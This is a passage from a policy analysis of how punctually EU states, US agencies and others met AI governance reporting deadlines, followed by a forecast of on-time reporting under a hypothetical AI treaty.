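Each state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and can penalise the companies behind them, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test AI products. The state must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, which authorities these are and choose one of them as the single point of contact.

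The same article requires member states to report on their authorities' money and staff and to assess whether these are adequate. The first report was due on 2 August 2025 and the next is due on 2 August 2027. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states meet, for discussion and possible recommendations.

Governments had a year's notice between the Act's entry into force and the deadline. On 26 June 2025 the Commission also emailed every member state a "courtesy reminder". In the attached letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the European Commission listed what to send and where. It also asked any state that would not have its law ready to describe the steps taken, the steps left and the expected date. A government could therefore reply on time that its bill was unfinished and still miss its legal duty.

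The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, still gives 2 August 2025 as the date for both duties.

### Counting the states that were on time

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, and others had made a choice but had not put it into law.

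The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks each country's progress, has the fullest later count. On 17 June 2026 it listed nine states with both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

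Three of the nine were certainly late. Italy's law took effect on 10 October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's on 1 January 2026. Denmark's took effect on the due date. The tracker gives no dates for the other five, so between one and six were on time, or 4 to 22 per cent. Even 22 per cent is below the 31 per cent on-time rate for first reports under Resolution 1540, which were only requested.

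The lower end is more likely. Euronews (2025) reported in mid-September that Ireland, which had designated about 15 authorities, described itself as one of the few states that were fully ready. After the deadline, 31 organisations complained in an open letter, published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, that "almost no Member State" had met its obligations. They were campaigning for stricter enforcement, but their description fits the dates of the national laws.

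Denmark's record is disputed too. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported in August that the country had not yet named its national supervisor. Both accounts could be right if Denmark's 2025 law covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. Otherwise, the number of countries that met the deadline could be zero.

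Only nine of the 27 states had finished by 17 June 2026. The median lag, which is that of the 14th state to finish, was therefore already more than ten months and still growing. The median lag for the 2025 climate plans was about nine months.

### Why the official list differs

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* is a public list of the single points of contact. In April 2026 it had entries for eight states, three marked as awaiting a final national decision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also counted eight a month earlier.

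Only five countries, Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia, are on both the Commission's list of eight and the tracker's list of nine. The Commission's list had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, but it included Latvia, where the tracker found only a government report suggesting which bodies to appoint.

Some of the gap is administrative delay. The Commission checks notifications before it publishes them, and Finland's entry was still blank three months after its law took effect. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, also found that some authorities named in national laws were missing from the Commission's databases.

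That September 2026 study gives a much more favourable picture. It maps 72 bodies in the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries, and finds a defined system of supervision in every country except Bulgaria and Iceland. By that standard, 26 of the 27 member states have made their arrangements. But these include Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had made no appointments by June, and the bodies the study names in Austria and Belgium are the ones the tracker lists only as expected choices. The study therefore probably counts plans as well as appointments. The share of member states that have complied is 33 or 96 per cent, depending mostly on whether an intended regulator counts.

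The true number has probably risen above nine since June. *Single Point of Contact*, an undated page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the German contact point as already existing. Poland's lower house passed its bill on 11 June 2026, with only the later stages remaining.

### Listing old bodies and empowering new ones

By June 2026, all 27 states had published lists of the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and data protection offices. The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 November 2024 for this related duty. Belgium listed 20 bodies and Austria 19, although neither had appointed a single AI supervisor.

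The two duties involve different work. A ministry can list bodies that already exist without asking parliament for anything. A supervisor needs powers to demand documents and impose fines, and departments may compete for the role or for the budget that comes with it. Climate reports and climate pledges differ in a similar way. The comparison slightly favors the rights lists, because states had nine more months to finish them.

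The lists also vary in length, which the count of 27 does not show. Hungary and Latvia each name one body, while Germany and Spain name 20. A short list may still be accurate, as with the short letters under Resolution 1540.

By June 2026, eight of the 15 member states with fewer than 10 million people had named both authorities, but only Italy had done so among the 12 larger ones. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have some of the best-resourced administrations in the world, were still working from drafts or proposals. A shortage of staff therefore does not explain which states were late in naming supervisors.

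Small states may have fewer regulators to coordinate. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, whereas the Dutch draft divides the work among ten authorities. The legal route also matters. Ireland and Hungary made their appointments by government regulation, which is quicker than an act of parliament. But Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia all passed laws, so the need for legislation slows governments but does not prevent them from making appointments.

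Some governments also started late. The Netherlands published its draft only in April 2026, eight months after the deadline, and the German cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026. Parliament cannot have caused the original delay in either country, because it had no bill to vote on. Luxembourg, by contrast, introduced its bill in December 2024 and had still not passed it 18 months later, which points to a slow parliament or a dispute.

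Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law, but it was late in designating a notifying authority. Its choice was still only a proposal in June 2026.

### Reports on money and staff

It is not clear how many states have sent the resource report that was also due on 2 August 2025. At most six can have sent a full report on time, because a government cannot assess the staffing of an authority it has not appointed. Others could have described a partial arrangement, as Spain could for its agency.

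In addition to its June letter, the Commission gave governments a detailed template for judging whether their authorities were adequate, according to *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The template helps officials write the report and lets the Commission compare the answers. It does less to address the awkwardness of a government reporting on whether it has given its own regulator enough money. Few finance ministers would want a shortfall admitted in an official document, so these reports could easily become pro forma.

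The main safeguard is discussion in the AI Board, where other governments could question an implausible answer. At the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance and other parts of the Act. Uuk's (2026) summary of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* does not mention the resource reports. This is weak evidence that the Board has neglected them, because it had met several times since the deadline and could have discussed them at an earlier meeting.

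States must also reassess their authorities' needs every year and update them if necessary. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring governments to update their policies, but states do not have to send the result to anyone, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have done it.

### How the EU responded to late states

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state that misses a deadline in EU law. The procedure starts with a letter of formal notice and can end at the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. No climate or human rights committee has a comparable power. Yet in April 2026, eight months after the deadline, the Commission still said only that it "may" use the procedure, on its page about market surveillance authorities.

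The Commission had moved faster on an earlier law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. States had to name coordinators for the act by 17 February 2024. Agence Europe reported that the Commission sent formal notices to six states on 24 April, 67 days later.

Governments failed to meet a similar duty under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing, on a scale similar to that under the AI Act. Agence Europe lists 18 states that received formal notices for not appointing an authority. Comparing that list with the June 2026 tracker would show whether the same governments were late again.

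| | Named both AI authorities by June 2026 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| 18 states with a notice under the Data Governance Act | 4 (22%) | 14 (78%) |
| The other 9 states | 5 (56%) | 4 (44%) |

States that had received a notice did worse the next time than those that had not. With so few states, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. It is consistent with the chemical weapons declarations, where the same governments tended to be late each year. The notices may have prompted the earlier appointments, but they did not make most of these governments punctual.

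The EU responded mainly by changing the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment adopted that summer, explains in its preamble that delays to national supervision and technical standards had made complying with the Act more burdensome than expected. It postponed some obligations on those who use AI. For example, certain users of high-risk systems must now assess the effects on fundamental rights from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

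Governments also have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies can test new AI systems. The AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor, became solely responsible for more systems, including those built into the largest online platforms, which leaves national authorities with less to do.

The postponement is defensible, because a company should not have to follow rules when no regulator exists to explain them. But it sets a poor precedent, because states' failure to appoint supervisors became one of the reasons for delaying the rules that those supervisors would enforce. A government that disliked the rules could therefore benefit from being late. There is no sign that any government delayed for that reason, but the next time EU states face such a deadline, they will know that missing it can help postpone the rules.

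### UNESCO's four-year reports

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls the Recommendation the first multilateral agreement on AI ethics and says it commits all 194 member states to principles such as transparency and fairness.

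A UNESCO recommendation does not legally bind governments to carry it out, so "commits" is too strong in the legal sense. Under UNESCO's constitution, however, members "shall" report on the action they have taken on its recommendations, at times the organisation sets. Resolution 1540 does the reverse, obliging states to take measures but only requesting a report.

States report every four years, and the first interval ended in November 2025. It is not clear how many reported. Any total will need careful reading, because dozens of countries have also completed a "readiness assessment", a voluntary study of their laws and institutions done with UNESCO's help. An assessment probably gives UNESCO more information than a short questionnaire would, but it does not count as the four-year report.

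### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten signatories that day. Only those that ratify the treaty must report on how they are applying it, first within two years of becoming a party and then "periodically".

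No report under the treaty can be late yet. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Even if five had ratified on the day it opened for signature, it would have entered into force on 1 January 2025 and the first reports would be due on 1 January 2027. It did not have five ratifications by the middle of 2025, so the first reports cannot be due before the autumn of 2027. It is not clear whether the treaty had entered into force by December 2026.

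The word "periodically" sets no interval between reports, much like "regularly" in the Paris Agreement, so the parties will have to agree on a timetable before a second report can be overdue.

### American federal agencies

US federal agencies have had to write the same kinds of document for longer than any foreign government has, though they are not states. Most have large staffs, and the White House can give them direct orders, which no treaty body can do to a state.

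Under a 2019 executive order, US agencies with regulatory powers had to set out how they would use those powers on AI, and the White House budget office made the plans due on 17 May 2021. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho reported finding plans from 5 of 41 agencies. Agencies also had to publish inventories of their own uses of AI, and roughly half or more had not. The researchers could count only public documents, so an agency that had sent its plan privately would appear to have sent nothing.

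Inventories then became common, though many were poor. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 inventories were complete, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate entries. A year later the budget office had inventories from 37 agencies, with more than 1,700 uses. The improvement could have come from Congress putting the inventory into law in 2022, or from agencies' experience with the earlier inventories.

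The budget office itself was two and a half years late in issuing guidance on federal use of AI. A law of December 2020 gave it 270 days, but it issued the guidance on 28 March 2024. Each agency then had to produce a compliance plan showing how it would follow the guidance. The time allowed for the plan started only when the guidance appeared, so no agency could be late with its plan before then. A slow human rights committee can postpone a state's next report in the same way.

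Agencies must also submit a new compliance plan within 180 days whenever the guidance changes, and otherwise every two years. The new administration replaced the guidance on 3 April 2025. An agency that had published its plan in September 2024 therefore needed another by 30 September 2025, after one year instead of two. The 24 largest agencies had to publish an AI strategy by the same date. It is not clear how many met the deadline. A government shutdown began the next day and would have further delayed any agency that had missed it.

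The law lets an agency state in writing that it does not use AI and does not expect to, instead of producing a plan. This option is sensible for a small commission, but such statements are becoming less plausible as AI becomes part of ordinary office software.

### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

In 2023 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a public reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised at the launch to take part, and 20 organisations had published reports by that September. That is more than had promised to, which looks better than anything governments have managed, but all of them volunteered.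 No company has a duty to report, so there is no list of missing reports and no on-time rate to compare with those of states. A developer with something to hide can stay out without anyone recording its absence, and participants can decide how much to reveal.

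## Forecasting compliance with an AI treaty's reporting and update duties

Suppose that 60 states join an AI treaty and must send each other two documents a year: a factual report on AI in their territory and an update of their AI policy. Judging by earlier treaties, about 30 states would send the first report on time, but only about six would send the first policy update on time. By the next due date, about 46 states would have sent the first report and about 36 the first update. These estimates have wide ranges, and the count of states would mean little if one missing state had half the world's AI hardware.

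### Proposals for an AI treaty

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. The wording comes from *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera story. The article adds that international regulation looks distant while the United States and China compete for the lead.

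Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A day later he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments could hardly do either without sending one another documents, though he did not specifically ask for national reports.

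Even if governments met his timetable, the first reports would be years away. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and its first progress reports were due in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals for controlling AI hardware as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computation and impose unusually detailed reporting duties. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would have to submit a register of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections. Parties would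 have to update it at least every 90 days, report medium-sized training runs before they start, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

A party would therefore owe about 40 registers in ten years, compared with 15 to 17 periodic reports for a state that has joined most of the UN human rights treaties. It would owe no policy updates, because the agreement itself sets the rules.

Other drafts are much vaguer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides for a review conference at least once a year. An online discussion, *international treaty for global compute caps*, quotes a draft clause under which states would "self-report" large concentrations of advanced hardware. One commenter pointed out that the draft does not define a large concentration. The quoted clause also gives no date by which states must report, so no report under it could be classed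 as late.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that specify how to verify or enforce an AI agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how computing power is used.

The idea of policy updates comes mainly from the Paris Agreement. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations), former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes voluntary national commitments with regular updates, backed by mandatory incident reports and independent testing. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) suggests a UN roadmap with minimum standards for documentation and disclosure.

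The invented treaty in this forecast combines the two approaches. Each party must submit a factual report on AI chips, large training runs and serious incidents, and a policy update on what its government plans to do about AI. Both are due on 31 March every year, and ministers from all 60 parties meet each December.

### Starting from the climate record

A forecast of compliance with an AI treaty starts from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose compliance rate serves as a first estimate. The Paris Agreement's progress reports (BTRs) are the natural reference class for the treaty's factual report, because both mostly describe existing facts. National climate plans (NDCs) are the closest match for the policy update, because both require a new political decision.

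The table takes the share of parties that had submitted each climate document and applies it to a group of 60 states. For example, 60 per cent of the parties with a binding deadline submitted their BTR on time, which gives 36 states (0.60 × 60).

| Time since the due date | NDCs submitted | Policy updates, of 60 | BTRs submitted | Factual reports, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 5 | 60% | 36 |
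| 8 months (NDC) or 9 months (BTR) | 33% | 20 | 77% | 46 |
| 12 months (estimated) | 68% | 41 | 82% | 49 |
| 13 months (NDC) or 15 months (BTR) | 72% | 43 | 87% | 52 |

The 12-month figures matter most for a yearly duty because the next documents are due at 12 months. The Paris compliance committee made no count at that point, so these figures are estimates based on the assumption that submissions arrived at a steady pace between the nearest counts.

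Even if each state had exactly a 60 per cent chance of filing its factual report on time, luck alone could easily put the number of punctual reports anywhere between 28 and 44. A bigger uncertainty is whether the climate documents are the right comparison. If states instead matched the 31 per cent on-time rate for first reports under Resolution 1540, 19 factual reports would arrive on time, and at the rate for yearly chemical weapons declarations, 44 to 46 would.

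The EU's deadline for naming AI supervisors is a smaller reference class than the climate plans, but it is more similar to the policy update. Between 4 and 22 per cent of member states met the deadline, and more than ten months after it, a third had finished. If the climate plans are given three times the weight of the EU deadline, the estimate is that about 10 per cent of states (6) will submit the update on time and about 60 per cent (36) will have done so a year later.

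### Adjusting for AI

A few countries have most of the world's advanced AI. The United States, China and the EU have over half of the most powerful data centres, while more than 150 countries have none, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency cited by Camelli and de Mooij. This concentration could make an AI treaty's members more punctual than parties to the Paris Agreement, because the states with the most to report have large administrations and many others could send an almost empty form. Among parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, those with larger chemical industries were also more punctual.

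The BTR rate leaves out 75 least developed and small island states, which had no binding deadline. If 20 of the AI treaty's 60 parties were such states and 17 per cent of them reported on time, as they did with the BTR, the number of on-time reports would fall from 36 to 27 (40 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.17). That figure is probably too low, since the AI treaty would give these states a binding date. The two effects roughly cancel out, so the forecast needs no adjustment for them. The G20 economies were about as late with their climate plans as everyone else, which suggests that large administrations do not help much with policy updates.

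Companies hold most of the facts that would go into a factual report, such as how many chips a cloud provider has. The report should be easy to compile once governments can demand these figures, but in the first year many would still need a law that lets them do so. They could not collect the figures directly from the hardware, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that chips cannot yet meter their own use reliably enough for a treaty.

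Public records would help only in part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15 per cent to the buildings that house them. Companies also sometimes miss deadlines. ITU cites a campaigners' count of AI developers that had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, which found that six had fully met their commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

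The need for new laws justifies lowering the first year's on-time rate by about ten percentage points, which leaves 30 factual reports on time. Some governments would catch up within the year, so the 12-month figure drops by only five points, from 49 reports to 46.

Palacio argues that the United States and China each fear that falling behind would leave them vulnerable, which encourages secrecy and mistrust. A government might delay its report to hide a military data centre, but it could also report on time and leave the data centre out. States with frequent torture, for example, were about as likely to report on torture as states with none on record. Rivals also have a reason to report on time, because a government that has not sent its own figures is in a weak position to demand another's.

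Secrecy is more likely to make factual reports incomplete than late. Some policy updates, however, could come later because a government may wait to see what its rivals promise, as China could with its 2025 climate plan.

AI also changes much faster than emissions do. Because digital developments can spread quickly, Scher and colleagues would give a party only five days to answer another party's concerns about a possible violation, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

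The pace of change in AI could delay a policy update, since a new model or law may make the draft outdated before ministers approve it. It could also speed up the work, because ministers pay attention to a fast-moving subject and revising a one-year-old policy takes less effort than setting a climate target for the next decade. This advantage may roughly offset the delays from rivalry, so the forecast for policy updates stays the same.

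| | On time | Likely range | Submitted by the next due date | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reports, of 60 | 30 | 19 to 46 | 46 | 33 to 54 |
| Policy updates, of 60 | 6 | 2 to 13 | 36 | 15 to 45 |

The ranges should contain the true result about four times in five, though this is a judgement and not a calculation. The on-time ranges come from the other reference classes. The low figure of 33 factual reports is based on the pace of first reports under Resolution 1540. The low figure of 15 policy updates is the number expected if the ministers' conference had no effect. Before the summer of 2025, parties were submitting fewer than three climate plans a month, and at that pace only about a quarter of them would have submitted after a year.

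The European Union could widen these ranges further. If its 27 members joined the treaty and submitted a joint policy, as they do on climate, one dispute within the EU would make 27 of the 60 parties' updates late.

This forecast covers only the first year. Factual reports should become more punctual once governments have the necessary laws and a standard form, and the share submitted on time might approach the roughly three quarters seen under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Policy updates seem less likely to improve in this way, because the reasons for delay would return with every new decision. A state that missed a year would owe two updates, unless the treaty body accepted combined documents, as the human rights committees do.

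### Counting computing power instead of states

These forecasts give every party equal weight. For a treaty on advanced AI, how much of the world's computing power the reports cover might matter more. There are no reliable figures for each country's share, partly because one country's companies often own data centres in another, so the shares below are invented. State A has 50 per cent of the parties' computing power and State B has 20 per cent. Eight medium-sized states have 2.5 per cent each, and the other fifty have 0.2 per cent each.

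| Reports that arrive on time | Share of parties | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The fifty small states only | 83% | 10% |
| Every state except A | 98% | 50% |
| Every state except A and B | 97% | 30% |
| A and B only | 3% | 70% |

State A's report covers five times as much computing power as the reports of all fifty small states combined. A secretariat could truthfully announce that 83 per cent of parties had reported while knowing nothing about 90 per cent of the hardware.

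Weighting states by computing power does not change the average forecast if every state is equally likely to submit on time. If each state has a 50 per cent chance, the expected share is 50 per cent by either measure. But the weighted share is much less predictable. It would typically fall within about 27 percentage points of the average, compared with about 6 points for the share of parties.

The treaty's coverage of computing power is about as unpredictable as it would be with three or four equal members, because a few states decide the outcome. A standard way to measure this is to square each state's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total, which gives 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.2² + 8 × 0.025² + 50 × 0.002²) ≈ 3.4.

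The forecast for policy updates gives each state a 60 per cent chance of submitting within a year. If States A and B decide independently, the chance that both submit in that time is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). If they watch each other, that chance could be higher, because one state's submission might prompt the other's, but the chance that neither submits would then be higher too. These estimates don't apply if State A stays out of the treaty, as the United States now does with the Paris Agreement.

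Weighting by computing power gives little weight to small states, even though one could host a dangerous project or serve as a route for smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would enable more states to break an agreement. A treaty body should publish both measures, and the count of small states would become more important as the hardware requirements fell.

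### How the treaty's design could change the forecast

The estimates below are rough judgements that draw on how states responded under other treaties. None comes from a controlled comparison.

| Change to the treaty | Extra factual reports on time | Extra policy updates on time |
|---|---|---|
| Due date just before the ministers' conference | 0 to 5 | 10 to 20 |
| Permanent funding for reporting staff | 3 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
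| A public review that goes ahead without the report | 2 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Loss of easy access to AI chips after a long delay | 4 to 10 | 0 |

The invented treaty already has a fixed calendar date, but judging by the September 2025 cut-off for climate plans, a date alone may do little to bring in policy updates on time. The conference seems to matter more, since a quarter of all parties submitted in the 38 days before COP30. A quarter of 60 is 15, the middle of the range in the table. Much of this improvement would come from counting late updates as on time, though. If the due date moved from March to December, an update that arrived in December would meet the deadline without arriving any earlier.

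Funding would mainly help poorer states submit factual reports, especially if it paid for permanent staff, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does. It would do little to speed up policy updates that ministers were delaying. Such funding is also far from certain. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance no extra money from its regular budget.

A review on a fixed date would remove the advantage of staying silent, particularly if other governments could use company records and satellite images to question the absent state. The effect would appear mostly in the 12-month figures, because a late state could still submit its report until the hearing. But reviewing 60 states every year would take about 70 per cent as many hearings as all the UN human rights committees combined expected to hold in 2026. Reviewing each state every three years, or 20 states a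 year, would be easier to sustain.

Access to chips is the strongest incentive available for an AI treaty. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, members would normally allow AI chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Governments could suspend this easier access for any member whose factual report was, say, six months late. As under the CITES rule on wildlife trade, there would be time for warnings, and the suspension would end as soon as the report arrived.

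This threat would work best on states that import chips. It would work worst on the two most important states, the United States and China, because under the draft they would initially be the only members of the council that controls the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. Applying the penalty to policy updates would be unwise, because a government could avoid it by resubmitting last year's text.

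Adding the middle of each range to the forecast would give about 48 factual reports and 24 policy updates on time. Because the same late states would respond to several of these changes, about 42 reports and 22 updates are more realistic. Even with all four changes, most states would probably miss the deadline for the policy update.

### Objections to the reference classes

Critics might object that an AI treaty would be more like nuclear arms control than climate diplomacy. Scher and colleagues take many of their precedents from arms control, such as the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on where their strategic weapons were. Two rivals that count each other's weapons have strong reasons to insist on punctual reports. The same could well be true of the United States and China, which have so much of the hardware that their reports would cover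 a large share of computing power.

It is a weaker guide for the other 58 parties, most of which would not be anyone's main rival in AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better arms control precedent for them because it has nearly universal membership as well as inspections. Its on-time rate is already the top of the range for factual reports. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective.

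The forecast for factual reports may instead be too generous. Governments had nine years to prepare for the first BTR, and international funds paid for poorer countries' reports. An AI treaty might allow much less time. Under the Scher draft, a government would have to find and list every cluster above the threshold within 120 days, and according to the draft's notes, groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. With so little time, the first on-time rate would more likely be near the 31 per cent for Resolution 1540, which gave states six months, than 50 per cent.

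### Whether late reports are good enough

Most states submit eventually, but lateness would be a bigger problem for yearly AI policies than it is for climate plans. A climate plan that arrives nine months late still has more than four years of its five-year cycle left, while an AI policy that late has only three months left.

If climate parties submitted at a steady pace between counts, 32 per cent had a current NDC and 72 per cent a current BTR on an average day of the first year. At those rates, about 19 of 60 policy updates and 43 of 60 factual reports would be current, before any adjustment for AI.

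How useful a late report is depends on its purpose. A late list of laws and responsible officials is still useful, because most of it will not have changed. A late figure for chip purchases is less useful. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubled every nine months, figures nine months old would show half the computing power now being sold per quarter. A late warning of a dangerous training run is almost useless, because the training may be over.

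A treaty could set different deadlines for different kinds of information. Companies could send chip counts every quarter in a standard format, with a copy to the treaty's secretariat, while governments could describe their laws every two or three years. Fewer documents would then need a minister's approval. Policy decisions could still be late, but they would hold up less of the urgent information.

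### What would prove the forecast wrong

Several deadlines fall before any AI treaty's first reports are likely to be due. If the results at any of them differ enough from earlier rounds, that would be a reason to revise the forecast.

| Deadline | Result | Revision to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026: second BTRs | Fewer than 45% of parties with a binding date are on time | Lower the forecast for factual reports |
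| 31 December 2026: second BTRs | More than 75% are on time | Raise it, because practice helps more than assumed |
| 2 August 2027: EU states' reports on the resources of their AI authorities | Fewer than a third are on time | Lower the forecast for factual reports |
| 11 February 2030: next NDCs | More than 30% are on time | Raise the forecast for policy updates |

The EU reports are a particularly useful test because they concern AI and describe existing staff and budgets, but a low reporting rate would partly reflect the earlier delay in naming supervisors.

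An AI treaty's first deadline would be the best test of this forecast. The forecast range is 19 to 46 factual reports and no more than 13 policy updates submitted on time. The difference between the two counts would be more informative than either count alone. The forecast is for about 24 more factual reports than policy updates by the due date. If the difference were smaller than ten, the assumption that states are slower to send new decisions than descriptions of existing facts would probably be wrong for AI.
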